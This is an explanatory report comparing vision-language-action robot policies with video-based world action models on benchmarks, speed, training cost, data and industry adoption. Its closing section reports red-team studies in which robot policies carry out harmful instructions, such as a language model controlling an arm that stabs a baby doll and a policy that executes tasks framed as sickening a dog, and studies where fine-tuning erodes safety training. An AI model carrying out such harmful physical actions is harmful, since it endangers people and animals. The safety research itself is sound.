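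The networks' internal features may explain this. With more human video, the VLA's features for people and for robots moved closer together, much as Levine's colleague Suraj Nair had found, but the WAM's did not. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a network that draws the next frame has to represent whether the hand in it is skin or metal, while a network that only predicts movement doesn't. If they are right, this is a real disadvantage for WAMs, though predicting features instead of pixels might reduce it.

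The evidence for Fan's forecast that human video will replace most remote-control recordings is mixed. More video improved predictions of wrist position but did not consistently reduce errors in wrist rotation or fingertip position for either policy. Estimating finger positions from video is error-prone, and robot fingers make contact differently from human ones. EgoScale used more than ten times as much video, so this study doesn't rule out better finger predictions at that scale.

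### Finished policies with unequal training

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) addresses the question most directly but is the least controlled, because it compares policies that different developers trained in different ways. The team, at Huawei and the University of Toronto, also built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus to RoboTwin's two-armed tasks.

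| Test | π0.5 (VLA) | Cosmos Policy (WAM) | LingBot-VA (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 98.5% | – |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 82.2% | – |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 78.4% | – | 92.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | 58.6% | – | 74.2% |

The VLA and a WAM each won one of the two robustness tests, and the results are still split when the same WAM is used in both. Ma, Xue and colleagues list a LIBERO-Plus score of 69.5% for LingBot-VA, which is 16 points behind π0.5, but LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by nearly 16 points on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. It was already 14 points ahead in unaltered scenes, so most of that lead has little to do with robustness.

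Limited fine-tuning on RoboTwin probably explains part of π0.5's gap. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves for 60,000 steps of 64 examples, or about 3.8 million examples in total. JAM's VLM policy trained on about 27 million examples and scored 89.7% in clean scenes, although it had no other robot training. VLAs can evidently do much better on this benchmark than π0.5's 78.4%.

Training data before fine-tuning was just as unequal. π0.5 and LingBot-VA had both learned from large collections of robot recordings, and π0.5 had also learned from web images and spoken instructions. The only robot data Cosmos Policy learned from was demonstrations of the test tasks, yet it came within 3.5 points of π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. This is some of the best evidence for Fan's claim that a video backbone reduces the need for robot data.

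But robot data helps video policies. On RoboTwin's clean scenes, LingBot-VA scored 92.9% after its robot training and 80.6% when its developers started directly from Wan. In the same comparison, π0.5 scored 82.7%. Fast-WAM also started directly from Wan but reached 91.9%, so a better design can apparently make up for most of the missing robot data on this test.

Zhang and colleagues found that WAMs performed well despite noise, poor lighting and clutter on both benchmarks. LingBot-VA did badly when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed, and the team concluded that knowledge from video helps little when the geometry of a scene changes. Faster-WAM's large improvement in the camera test suggests that the weakness comes partly from how these policies use their backbones, and that engineers can fix at least some of it.

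### One action module for every backbone

Differences in the attached parts weaken JAM's comparison of backbones. In *Grounding PI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) connected every backbone to the same action module and used the same robot data and training budget for each. They tested ordinary VLMs, video generators, VLMs specialised in locating objects, and VLMs with extra training on robot scenes. The test tasks came from RoboTwin 2.0 and from RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated benchmark for a humanoid with hands.

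The paper's own model, GroundingPI, came first in five of six tests. It is a four-billion-parameter VLM that learned to mark the position of objects named in an instruction, including small ones in crowded scenes. In the four tests with unfamiliar scenes or objects, the runner-up was always another specialised VLM, so neither Wan nor NVIDIA's Cosmos generator placed in the top two. On RoboCasa-GR1, GroundingPI scored 28.8% with half the demonstrations, while the best rival scored 27.8% with three quarters of them.

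This is good evidence for VLMs with precise vision, although it comes from the developers of the winning model. It is weaker evidence against video backbones. The shared method appears to train every backbone on actions alone, and JAM's results indicate that Wan scores at least ten points lower on LIBERO-Plus when trained without future prediction. The same action module can also suit one backbone better than another. The scores are also low. GroundingPI reached 66.2% when trained and tested on all of RoboTwin's scenes, while JAM's smaller VLM reached 89.8% on the same benchmark with a different recipe.

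The result also seems to conflict with *VLM4VLA*, which found that extra training in skills such as pointing did not reliably improve control. GroundingPI had much more of this training, up to 221 billion tokens, and robot performance rose with the amount. GroundingPI also has a different vision encoder from the VLMs it beat. Since *VLM4VLA* traced most of a VLM's weakness to the encoder, this difference could account for some of the gain.

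### Giving a language backbone a sense of the future

JAM's VLM gained four points from predicting the future. Ma and colleagues, whose comparison of prediction targets favoured DINOv3, also tested four ways of adding such predictions to a two-billion-parameter VLM. In the simplest, which closely resembles JAM, the VLM learns to predict future image features from its current ones. The other three add special tokens for the future, a parallel network that predicts it, or a separate predictor whose output goes to the action expert.

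All four designs raised the LIBERO-Plus score, from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. Gains were much larger on long tasks: in RoboTwin's clean scenes, short tasks improved by 5.5 to 8.6 points, while tasks of more than 300 steps improved by 16.5 to 26.3 points from a baseline of 30.7%. On a real arm, the average success rate across four tasks, some with moving objects, rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%. The parallel network did best on both LIBERO-Plus and the real arm. A control experiment indicated that the predictions helped more than the extra parameters did.

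A policy already trained on robot data is harder to improve. When Ma and colleagues added the JAM-like method to π0.5, its RoboTwin scores fell by more than five points, possibly because the new loss disturbed features learned in earlier robot training. The parallel network raised the scores by two to three points. Lin and colleagues improved π0.5 with a similar training signal in *JEPA-WAM*, so the drop is avoidable. Still, a developer with a well-trained VLA can't assume that JAM's gains will carry over.

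The same experiments give a rough idea of how much robot data matters. When the VLM without robot pretraining learned only from clean scenes, it succeeded in 12.7% of randomised ones, and the best of the four future-prediction methods raised this to 14.8%. π0.5, also fine-tuned on clean scenes, succeeded in 46.4%. Future prediction therefore closed about two points of a 34-point gap. π0.5 also has a different backbone, so the gap can't all be attributed to its earlier training.

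### A video loss that seemed indispensable

A result in *TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict JAM outright. The policy is built on a two-billion-parameter video generator and treats each action as if it were a small patch of video. As in Fast-WAM, the robot doesn't generate video while it works. With its full training recipe, the policy scored 58% on a version of LIBERO after a short training run, but it scored 0% without the video loss. JAM's Wan policy, by contrast, scored 95.3% on LIBERO without any loss on the future.

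The difference lies in the training data. Collins and colleagues gave their policy recorded actions only for LIBERO-90, a separate set of tasks. For the test tasks, it had only videos. The policy could learn about those tasks only through the video loss, so removing the loss also removed the data. Three other policies that learned only from the recorded actions scored between 0% and 2%. JAM had recorded actions for every test task, so it could learn the tasks without predicting what would happen next.

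The two results are consistent, since a loss on future images is useful but optional when every recording includes actions, and necessary when many recordings don't. TAPESTRY's test doesn't show that this loss has to involve generating video, because Collins and colleagues did not try predicting features from the same unlabelled clips. VLA-JEPA learned from human video in roughly that way, with mixed results.

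Collins and colleagues tested a policy on a real two-armed robot, where it succeeded in 28 of 30 trials. When they removed the large collection of human, internet and other robots' video from its training, it succeeded in 20. When they also removed the video loss, it succeeded in 19, so that loss made little difference once only the laboratory's own recordings remained. In three unfamiliar situations, such as putting a toy brick on a boomerang, the full policy succeeded in 10 of 15 trials and both reduced versions failed every time. The trials were few, but the results support the view that a video backbone is valuable chiefly because it lets a policy learn from recordings that have no action labels.

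### What simulated benchmarks leave out

Simulated rankings can reverse on a real robot. LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by 92.2% to 79.8% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark. Ma, Xue and colleagues, who were developing a rival policy, trained both on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks with a real Franka arm. π0.5 succeeded in 86.3% of trials and LingBot-VA in 52.5%. LingBot-VA handled picking and placing well but succeeded only 10% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at arranging a dish and utensils. It ran so slowly on their computer that the robot often acted on old images. A simulator can pause while the policy computes, so slow computation needn't affect a simulated score.

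On the same test, Faster-WAM scored 81.3% and Fast-WAM scored 80.0%. The gap was 27 points on LIBERO-Plus, but the real tasks didn't include the deliberate changes that had separated the two policies there. The 80 trials per policy are also too few to distinguish either one from π0.5.

LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin mostly change the appearance or layout of tasks that the policy has already practised, and RoboCasa-GR1 adds unfamiliar objects. None of these benchmarks tests whether a robot can make a new kind of movement, where DreamZero claims the largest advantage for video, or whether it can use the sort of knowledge Levine expects from language, such as that a dropped plate is dirty again. A fairer test of the two theories, which none of these studies ran, would train a VLM and a video generator of equal size on the same large set of robot recordings, give both a future-prediction loss and a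 well-designed action module, and then test them in unfamiliar homes on tasks that neither had practised.

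## Speed, cost, real-robot results and company choices

LingBot-VA did badly on a real Franka arm partly because it ran too slowly, a problem that may not show up in a simulator. A company choosing a robot policy has to consider speed, the cost of training, whether it can find enough data, and which results will also hold on real robots.

### Speed and stale pictures

π0.5 takes roughly 190 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, while WAMs that generate video take between 590 and 800, according to Moritz Reuss's survey for NVIDIA. The exact times depend on the hardware and the length of the chunk.

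DreamZero was much slower at first. A simple version running on a single graphics chip needed 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of actions, because the 14-billion-parameter network had to run 16 denoising steps. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds, a 38-fold speed-up that gives the robot a new chunk about seven times a second. Part of that reduction came from splitting the work between two chips, since DreamZero runs its network twice at each step, with and without the instruction. The team also reused the previous result whenever the direction of the correction had barely changed, which cut the 16 full steps to about four. Together with more efficient code and lower-precision arithmetic, these changes brought the time down to about 350 milliseconds.

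The rest of the gain came from a change in training. DreamZero normally learns from video and actions that contain equal proportions of noise. In a final training stage called DreamZero-Flash, the video is on average seven-eighths noise, while the actions can have any amount. The network learns to work out the movement while the video is still very noisy, so one denoising step is enough. Ye and colleagues report little loss of performance. However, the faster version gives a person less of a video plan to check before the robot moves.

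The 38-fold speed-up also requires GB200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. On the older H100s, the highest reported speed-up is 9.6-fold, which brings the time per chunk to about 0.6 seconds.

Long action chunks make slow computation less of a problem. Each DreamZero chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, and the network computes the next one while the robot executes the current one. If computing a chunk took 5.7 seconds, the robot would run out of commands and stand still for about four seconds. At 800 milliseconds it would never have to stop, so a policy four times slower than π0.5 could still move the robot smoothly.

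But long chunks don't help when something unexpected happens. Suppose a cup starts to slip just after the cameras take the picture for the current run. The robot can't respond to the slip until the next run finishes. If each run starts as soon as the last one ends, the longest delay is about twice the computing time. That is 0.3 seconds for DreamZero at its fastest, 0.4 for π0.5 and 1.6 for a WAM that takes 800 milliseconds. On a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second, a parcel would travel 6, 8 and 32 centimetres in those times, so the slowest policy would probably miss it.

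Published frequencies are easy to misread because some measure chunks per second and others measure individual commands. DreamZero's 7 Hz is the number of new chunks it produces per second. Cosmos 3 Edge, the four-billion-parameter WAM, runs at 15 Hz on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. NVIDIA gives that figure as the control rate, the number of commands the robot follows per second. Each run of the model produces 32 commands, which last about two seconds, so a run could take that long without interrupting the movement. The 15 Hz figure therefore doesn't show that Cosmos 3 Edge reacts faster than DreamZero.

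The same caution applies to LingBot-VA 2.0. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 225 Hz, but this is a rate of execution while the model predicts in parallel, so it probably counts commands too. The new design is still clearly faster than the old one. Each step uses only part of the network's weights, and the model corrects its predictions with the latest real image so that it doesn't plan from an outdated guess.

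Making a WAM small enough for an onboard computer lowers its success rate. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, Cosmos 3 Edge succeeds in 22.9% of trials, compared with 36.8% for the 16-billion-parameter version and 28.0% for π0.5, a VLA slightly smaller than Edge. With 1,200 trials per policy, the gap between Edge and π0.5 is nearly three times its standard error. VLAs therefore still seem to have an advantage when the whole policy has to fit on the robot.

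### What training costs

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a network is

$$C \approx 6NT,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights being trained and $T$ is the number of tokens processed. For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in about twice as much arithmetic when training works out the corrections. That makes six operations in all.

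DreamZero trained for 100,000 steps with 128 examples per step. Reuss estimates that each example contained about 8,361 tokens, or 107 billion tokens in total. The cost is then

$$C \approx 6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (107 \times 10^{9}) \approx 9 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, or 9 ZFLOPs. On his assumptions, one H100 would need about 8,400 hours.

This leaves out the training of Wan, the video generator that DreamZero started from. Wan's developers have not published how many tokens they trained it on, so Reuss borrowed a figure of 500 billion from another video model, Summer-22B. He compared the total with that of VLA Foundry, a small open VLA whose developers trained every part themselves, including the language model.

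| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA Foundry: language model | 1.23 billion | 800 billion | 5.9 ZFLOPs |
| VLA Foundry: images and text | 1.32 billion | 51 billion | 0.4 ZFLOPs |
| VLA Foundry: robot actions | 1.65 billion | 56 billion | 0.6 ZFLOPs |
| **VLA Foundry, total** | | **907 billion** | **6.9 ZFLOPs** |
| Video route: video generator | 14 billion | 500 billion | 42 ZFLOPs |
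| Video route: robot training | 14 billion | 107 billion | 9 ZFLOPs |
| **Video route, total** | | **607 billion** | **51 ZFLOPs** |

The video route takes about 7.4 times as much compute. Reuss uses this gap to show how much compute WAMs need, and he gives the length of video sequences as a reason. But the video route processes a third fewer tokens in this comparison. It needs more compute because its network is about 11 times the size of the VLA's average across the three stages, and 11 times two thirds is roughly 7.4. A VLA with 14 billion parameters, trained on the same 907 billion tokens as the smaller VLA, would need about 76 ZFLOPs, more than the WAM.

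The gap therefore comes from comparing a large model with a small one. The comparison may still be fair in practice, because DreamZero did much worse with a five-billion-parameter backbone, while good VLAs often have only three or four billion parameters. If WAMs need to be large to work, they will also need more computation.

Few laboratories train a backbone themselves, so the compute needed to adapt one matters more to most of them. The length of video does increase that compute. A training example from DROID takes about 8,400 tokens for DreamZero and about 700 for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens. DreamZero is also a larger model, so each example takes over 50 times as much compute. Its total was only about 12 times higher (9 ZFLOPs against 0.77) because it trained on far fewer examples. But adapting a VLM into a VLA can also take a lot of compute. MolmoAct2, an open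 VLA, took 9,216 H100-hours to get from a VLM to a policy for DROID's robot, slightly more than Reuss's estimate for DreamZero.

### Where more data could come from

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in June 2026 that "data is the hardest problem" in robotics, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Jim Fan's estimate of three hours of usable recordings per robot per day shows why. At that rate, one robot would take over five months to record the 500 hours that DreamZero was trained on. Recording π0's 10,000 hours would take nine robots a year, and matching Generalist's 500,000 hours of hand recordings in a year would take more than 450 robots.

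A well-funded company could replace EgoScale's 21,000 hours of first-person human video with robot data, since about 19 robots could collect that many hours in a year. Human video would be much harder to replace at the scale Fan forecasts, because collecting ten million hours in a year would take more than 9,000 robots, each with a person steering it.

Whether so much video would be worth having depends on how quickly the benefits shrink. EgoScale found that its prediction error fell with the logarithm of the amount of video:

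$$L(D) = a - b \ln D$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting human hand movements, $D$ is the number of hours of video, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, so each equal improvement takes twice as much new video as the one before. Going from 21,000 hours to ten million would take nearly nine more doublings. The trend can't continue forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero, and nobody knows when it will level off.

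EgoScale is Fan's best evidence for human video, but its policy was a VLA, so it isn't evidence for WAMs. EgoStudy trained both kinds of policy on the same human video and found similar gains in success rates. Both projects used footage with estimated hand positions, which gave the VLAs something to imitate. Most online video has no such labels, and WAMs have an advantage there because predicting the next frames doesn't require them.

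LingBot-VA 2.0 goes further and extracts a substitute for action labels from ordinary video. One network compares the features of two consecutive frames, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, and describes the change in a short code. A second network uses only that code and the first frame to reconstruct the next one:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = K_t z_t + \delta_t$$

$K_t$ moves features from one part of the image to another, and $\delta_t$ adds what movement alone can't explain, such as an object coming into view. The code is much smaller than a frame, so it can't store a copy of one and has to encode what changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the model can then adapt from only 10 to 15 demonstrations.

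VLAs can learn from codes like these too, so the advantage may not last. For now, first-person video with good hand tracking seems to help VLAs and WAMs about equally, but WAMs should gain more from the much larger supply of ordinary video.

Robot recordings still matter a lot. π0.5, released in 2025, has stayed competitive longer than language models released around the same time. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the robotics blogger itcanthink thinks this is almost certainly due in part to the model's tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newer rivals lack. China may have an advantage in collecting such data. The Next Web reports that authorities in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have set up "data factories" to record robots at scale.

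### What RoboArena measures

RoboArena compares VLAs and WAMs on real robots in blind tests. Under the procedure in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Every site uses the same kind of Franka arm, but evaluators invent their own tasks. The first study collected 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven institutions.

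The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}} .$$

A policy gains more from beating a strong opponent than from beating a weak one. Atreya and colleagues also developed a version that estimates task difficulty, because two policies that both fail at a very hard task look equal even if one is much better at everything else. Its ranking was closer to the one from running every policy on every task.

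| Policy | Type | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 1475 | – |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 1592 | – |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1622 | – |
| DreamZero | WAM | 1750 | 1763 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | – | 1881 |
| Spirit v1.6 | VLA | – | 1924 |

The April scores come from NVIDIA's survey and the June scores from The Next Web. Atreya and colleagues give no formula for converting leaderboard points into win rates. If the leaderboard uses the standard Elo scale from chess, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$. DreamZero's 128-point lead over π0.5 would mean that evaluators preferred it about 68% of the time. This is not a success rate, because both policies may have failed, and evaluators often favoured one of two equally successful policies because it moved more quickly or confidently.

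A lead of that size does not require a different kind of backbone. π0-FAST is 117 points ahead of π0, although both use the same backbone and trained on DROID. They differ in how they represent actions. This change to a VLA's training recipe gained almost as many points as the gap between the best VLA and the best WAM in April.

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano later took first place and held it for two days in June, until Spirit v1.6, a VLA from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, overtook it. Spirit's 43-point lead would mean a win rate of only 56%. RoboArena also marked Spirit's score as based on a small sample, according to itcanthink. He adds that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them. Missing comparisons can distort a ranking if they aren't missing at random.

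RoboArena also does little to penalize slow policies. Developers run their own policies on remote servers, using any chips they like, and Atreya and colleagues found the extra delay negligible because most tasks involve stationary objects. DreamZero's rating is therefore weak evidence of how well it would cope with a moving conveyor belt.

### Newer rankings and the rise of agents

NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard covers more recent policies, but in simulation. In early December 2026 its results included the following.

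| Policy | Type | Parameters | Memory | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | – | – | 86.0% |
| Lakeside | "LWM" | 5 billion | 27 GB | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 30 GB | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | about 70 GB | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 69 GB | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 40 GB | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | over 8 GB | 28.0% |
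| DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 160 GB | 25.7% |

The best VLA scores three points higher than the best WAM, a gap that could be due to chance, and has less than a third as many parameters. Lakeside's label presumably stands for "latent world model". If so, LeCun's preferred kind of model is level with the best VLA on this test. The full list has 21 entries, and VLAs fill most of the lower half, largely because many of them are older. In the upper half, WAMs and VLM-WAM combinations outnumber VLAs by five to two. The sample is small, but it fits Reuss's impression that interest has shifted towards WAMs since 2025.

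NVIDIA says that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. But the two rankings differ on the most relevant pair, with π0.5 slightly ahead of DreamZero in RoboLab and well behind it in RoboArena. A strong correlation can come mainly from a few very weak policies that do badly on both benchmarks. *AnyRank* (2026), for example, used a video world model to predict the RoboArena results of seven policies, and found that the predictions looked good overall but ordered the policies poorly once the weakest was left out.

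The biggest change is that a language-model agent now tops the list, 35 points ahead of the best specialised policy. Such agents look at camera images, choose movements or write control code, check the result and try again. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, combines several benchmarks into an index. Large language models took the top two places in that index in November. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) attributes the recent jump to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On precision tasks, where GPT-6 Astra had been weak, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months after a year without measurable progress.

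These agents are still very slow. RoboColiseum is a simulated benchmark unrelated to the similarly named RoboColosseum. In one set of its instruction-following tests, an agent averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese press report. π0.5 could produce about 10,000 action chunks in that time. The four language models in the test beat specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial that fits Fan's complaint about nouns and verbs, the agent recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was told to use the handles.

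Playground also forecasts that, if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will succeed at 90% of the hardest tasks on a prominent real-robot benchmark by November 2027. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. This is one of the few forecasts in the field that can be checked, but it extrapolates from only three months, which included two major model releases. Even if it comes true, $12 is expensive for a simple task like putting away a plate, so cheaper, faster policies would still be useful as a layer below the language model, whether they are VLAs, WAMs or something else.

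### What companies are choosing

Companies have unpublished data about their robots, so their choices are useful evidence. Deployments are stronger evidence than announcements, but they are much harder to find.

Video companies have been moving into robotics. Runway's *Praxis-1* is a WAM with downloadable weights, built on the company's own video pretraining, and Black Forest Labs, known for its image generators, developed FLUX 3 Action. Both moves support Majumdar's argument that the film and media market will pay for better video models. They are weaker evidence that video is the best starting point, since a company that already owns a video generator would naturally use it.

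Robotics developers are building on different kinds of models. Reuss's survey lists Xiaomi's robotics team and NVIDIA's GR00T team as building on VLMs, and Ant Group, Rhoda AI, Mimic Robotics and Sereact as building on video or world models. Investors are still funding VLAs. Spirit AI announced a funding round of 1.5 billion yuan ($222 million), its fourth in three months, on the same day as its RoboArena result, according to The Next Web.

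NVIDIA is backing almost every approach. GR00T 2, the next generation of its VLA series, moves to a WAM. The company has also formed a coalition around Cosmos 3 that includes Runway, Black Forest Labs and the robotics company Skild AI. The change to GR00T is a strong sign of where NVIDIA's researchers think the field is going, but a weaker sign of what customers will use, because NVIDIA also wants to sell chips.

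There is less public evidence of commercial use, and it doesn't clearly favour WAMs. Physical Intelligence, whose policies have VLM backbones, had its first commercial deployment in 2025 and opened a paid service for outside developers in October 2026. Sereact uses its world model, Cortex 2.0, in industrial work. Figure didn't give a failure rate with its dishwasher video, so the video isn't evidence of a reliable product.

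A company can replace a VLA with a WAM and still use a language model to choose what the robot does next. LingBot-VA 2.0 has a VLM planner that runs about twice a second. The planner breaks a long job into steps, detects when each one is finished, and writes the next instruction along with a description of the scene and the expected movement. The video policy takes this text as input at the start of each action chunk. Two of the seven WAM entries on the RoboLab leaderboard also combine a WAM with a VLM.

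## What each outcome would mean for inherited alignment

According to the inherited-alignment argument, a robot that runs on a safety-trained language model should refuse harmful requests as a chatbot does, which would leave less work for safety methods designed for robots. That benefit would disappear if video generators or purpose-built networks replaced vision-language-action models.

Google has made a cautious version of the argument for its own robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes "initial assurances" that the safety standards of Google's other models also apply to its robot models. Later that year, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) stated that building on Gemini ensures alignment with Gemini's safety policies. But that claim is about conversation. The policies cover things like hate speech and personal information, and the tests used GR-ER 1.5, a model that reasons about scenes and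 answers in text, while a separate VLA moves the arms. Google adds other safeguards, including systems that prevent collisions.

A forum post, *open questions in physical ai safety*, argues that robot safety is more than "LLM safety, plus an actuator". It distinguishes action safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, meaning whether an action was right in context. A robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove may move perfectly and still make a terrible decision. Inherited alignment could help only with decision safety, because learning to refuse chat requests doesn't teach a network about joint limits.

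Inherited alignment can work only if four conditions hold. The backbone must have had safety training. The effects of that training must last through months of training on robot data. They must extend to the robot's motor commands, not only the text the model writes. Language backbones must also stay in the layer that decides what the robot does. If each condition had, say, a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

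### Was there any safety training to inherit?

Some of the best-known open VLAs probably started from models that nobody had trained to refuse anything. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) traces π0.5 to PaliGemma, a VLM built on Gemma 2B, and OpenVLA-OFT to a VLM built on Llama 2 7B. The PaliGemma checkpoint named in the paper is a raw pretrained model, not a chat assistant. Meta released Llama 2 in raw and chat versions, and trained only the chat version to refuse. The name "Llama 2 7B" normally refers to the raw version.

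A raw model is a reasonable choice for engineers who plan to retrain it on robot data. But using one limits what tests of these policies can show about whether alignment is inherited. If π0.5 obeys a harmful instruction, the most likely explanation is that its backbone didn't refuse such instructions before the robot training either. Policies built on Gemini are a better test, but outsiders can't examine their weights.

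### What survives robot training

Karne and Balaji added either a harmful reason or a harmless one of similar length to the instructions for five simulated kitchen tasks. In one task, the robot had to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the harmful reason was to make a dog sick. Some versions implied the harm, others stated it as a fact, and the bluntest announced it outright. π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with harmless reasons and in 95.4% to 96.6% with harmful ones, so the reason made essentially no difference.

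OpenVLA-OFT failed in all 560 runs that included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless. It had been trained on only one fixed instruction per task, and the extra sentence caused it to fail. These failures made it look much safer, and a test that counted only harmful requests would have given it a perfect safety score.

The researchers also checked whether the networks still represented harm internally. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless instructions using a network's features. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the original language models and VLMs, the probe scored close to 1. After robot training, its score for implied harm was 0.27 lower in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 lower in π0.5. For harm stated outright, the drops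 were 0.14 and 0.03. The web data that Physical Intelligence mixes into π0.5's training evidently did not fully preserve the model's representation of harm.

These drops are hard to interpret. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1, so the original models' scores may reflect vocabulary more than any representation of harm. Every model received the same text, so robot training did make some information in the models harder to read, but that information could also be partly vocabulary. Both policies also had extra training on LIBERO's fixed instructions, which by itself might teach a network to ignore additional words.

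Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which already had safety training, on 1,500 examples of racist stereotypes about faces. They asked it unrelated questions, and another model rated the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average rose from about 1 to 71 on questions about pictures but reached only 41 on text-only questions, so a developer who checks a robot's backbone only through text chat could miss much of the damage.

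Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39. However, they give the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. A larger problem is that their training data was deliberately harmful, unlike ordinary robot data such as recordings of shirt folding. The study shows that brief fine-tuning can undo safety training, but not that ordinary robot data does so. To test this directly, researchers could take a VLM that reliably refuses harmful requests, train it on harmless robot recordings, and repeat the requests.

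### Refusing in words but not in movements

GPT-6 Astra provides a cleaner test of whether refusals affect movement, because it has had safety training and can control a robot arm without any robot training that might have damaged its refusals. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test on real hardware in which GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions. It carried out 60, including stabbing a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts. In the other 38, it neither refused nor succeeded, so they are not evidence of caution.

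*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* also suggests why. A leading model says no when asked whether it would put a knife in a toy basket that children reach into, but it reaches for the knife when given the same instruction while controlling the arm. The control software repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement, but never for a judgment on whether to do the task. When the researchers added that question before the first movement, the model's answers would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the harmless ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the safety training was intact and the robot's software didn't use it.

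A similar gap appears even without a robot. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests for a text answer with harmful requests to point at something in a picture. On one test set, the model refused 78.0% of the text requests and 9.7% of the pointing requests. After training that included refusals in both formats, it refused 92.9% and 96.5%, respectively. Refusal seems to depend on the form of the output, and motor commands are much further from text than pointing is.

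Another problem is that most VLAs have no output for refusing. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) points out that each training recording starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. A policy trained on such data produces a chunk of actions for any input, including an empty instruction, and may then carry out a default task that nobody requested.

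Some evidence also suggests that a VLA's backbone can represent danger without this changing what the robot does. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) fed three VLAs generated videos of a robot causing harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire. As the harm became visible, features changed more sharply in the vision and language parts than in the part that produces actions. In most settings, the first predicted movement was towards the danger. But about two thirds of the measured reaction disappeared once they accounted for movement and other changes in the picture. They also did not compare these first movements with those in calm scenes, so the policies may simply tend to reach towards whatever is in front of them.

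### Refusals that robots learned

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) pairs tasks that require nearly the same movements but differ in whether the robot should do them, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. This helps distinguish refusal from lack of skill. A robot that can do only the safe task might be refusing the unsafe one, whereas a robot that fails at both is just bad at the movement.

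Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no unsafe examples. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at unsafe ones. The researchers then trained two of the policies again, adding an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm starts toward the objects but returns to its resting position before it does anything dangerous.

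| Policy | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | Safe tasks, with refusal training | Unsafe tasks, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 36% | 33% | 36% | 4% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | 25% | 22% | 26% | 1% |
| π0, real arm | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

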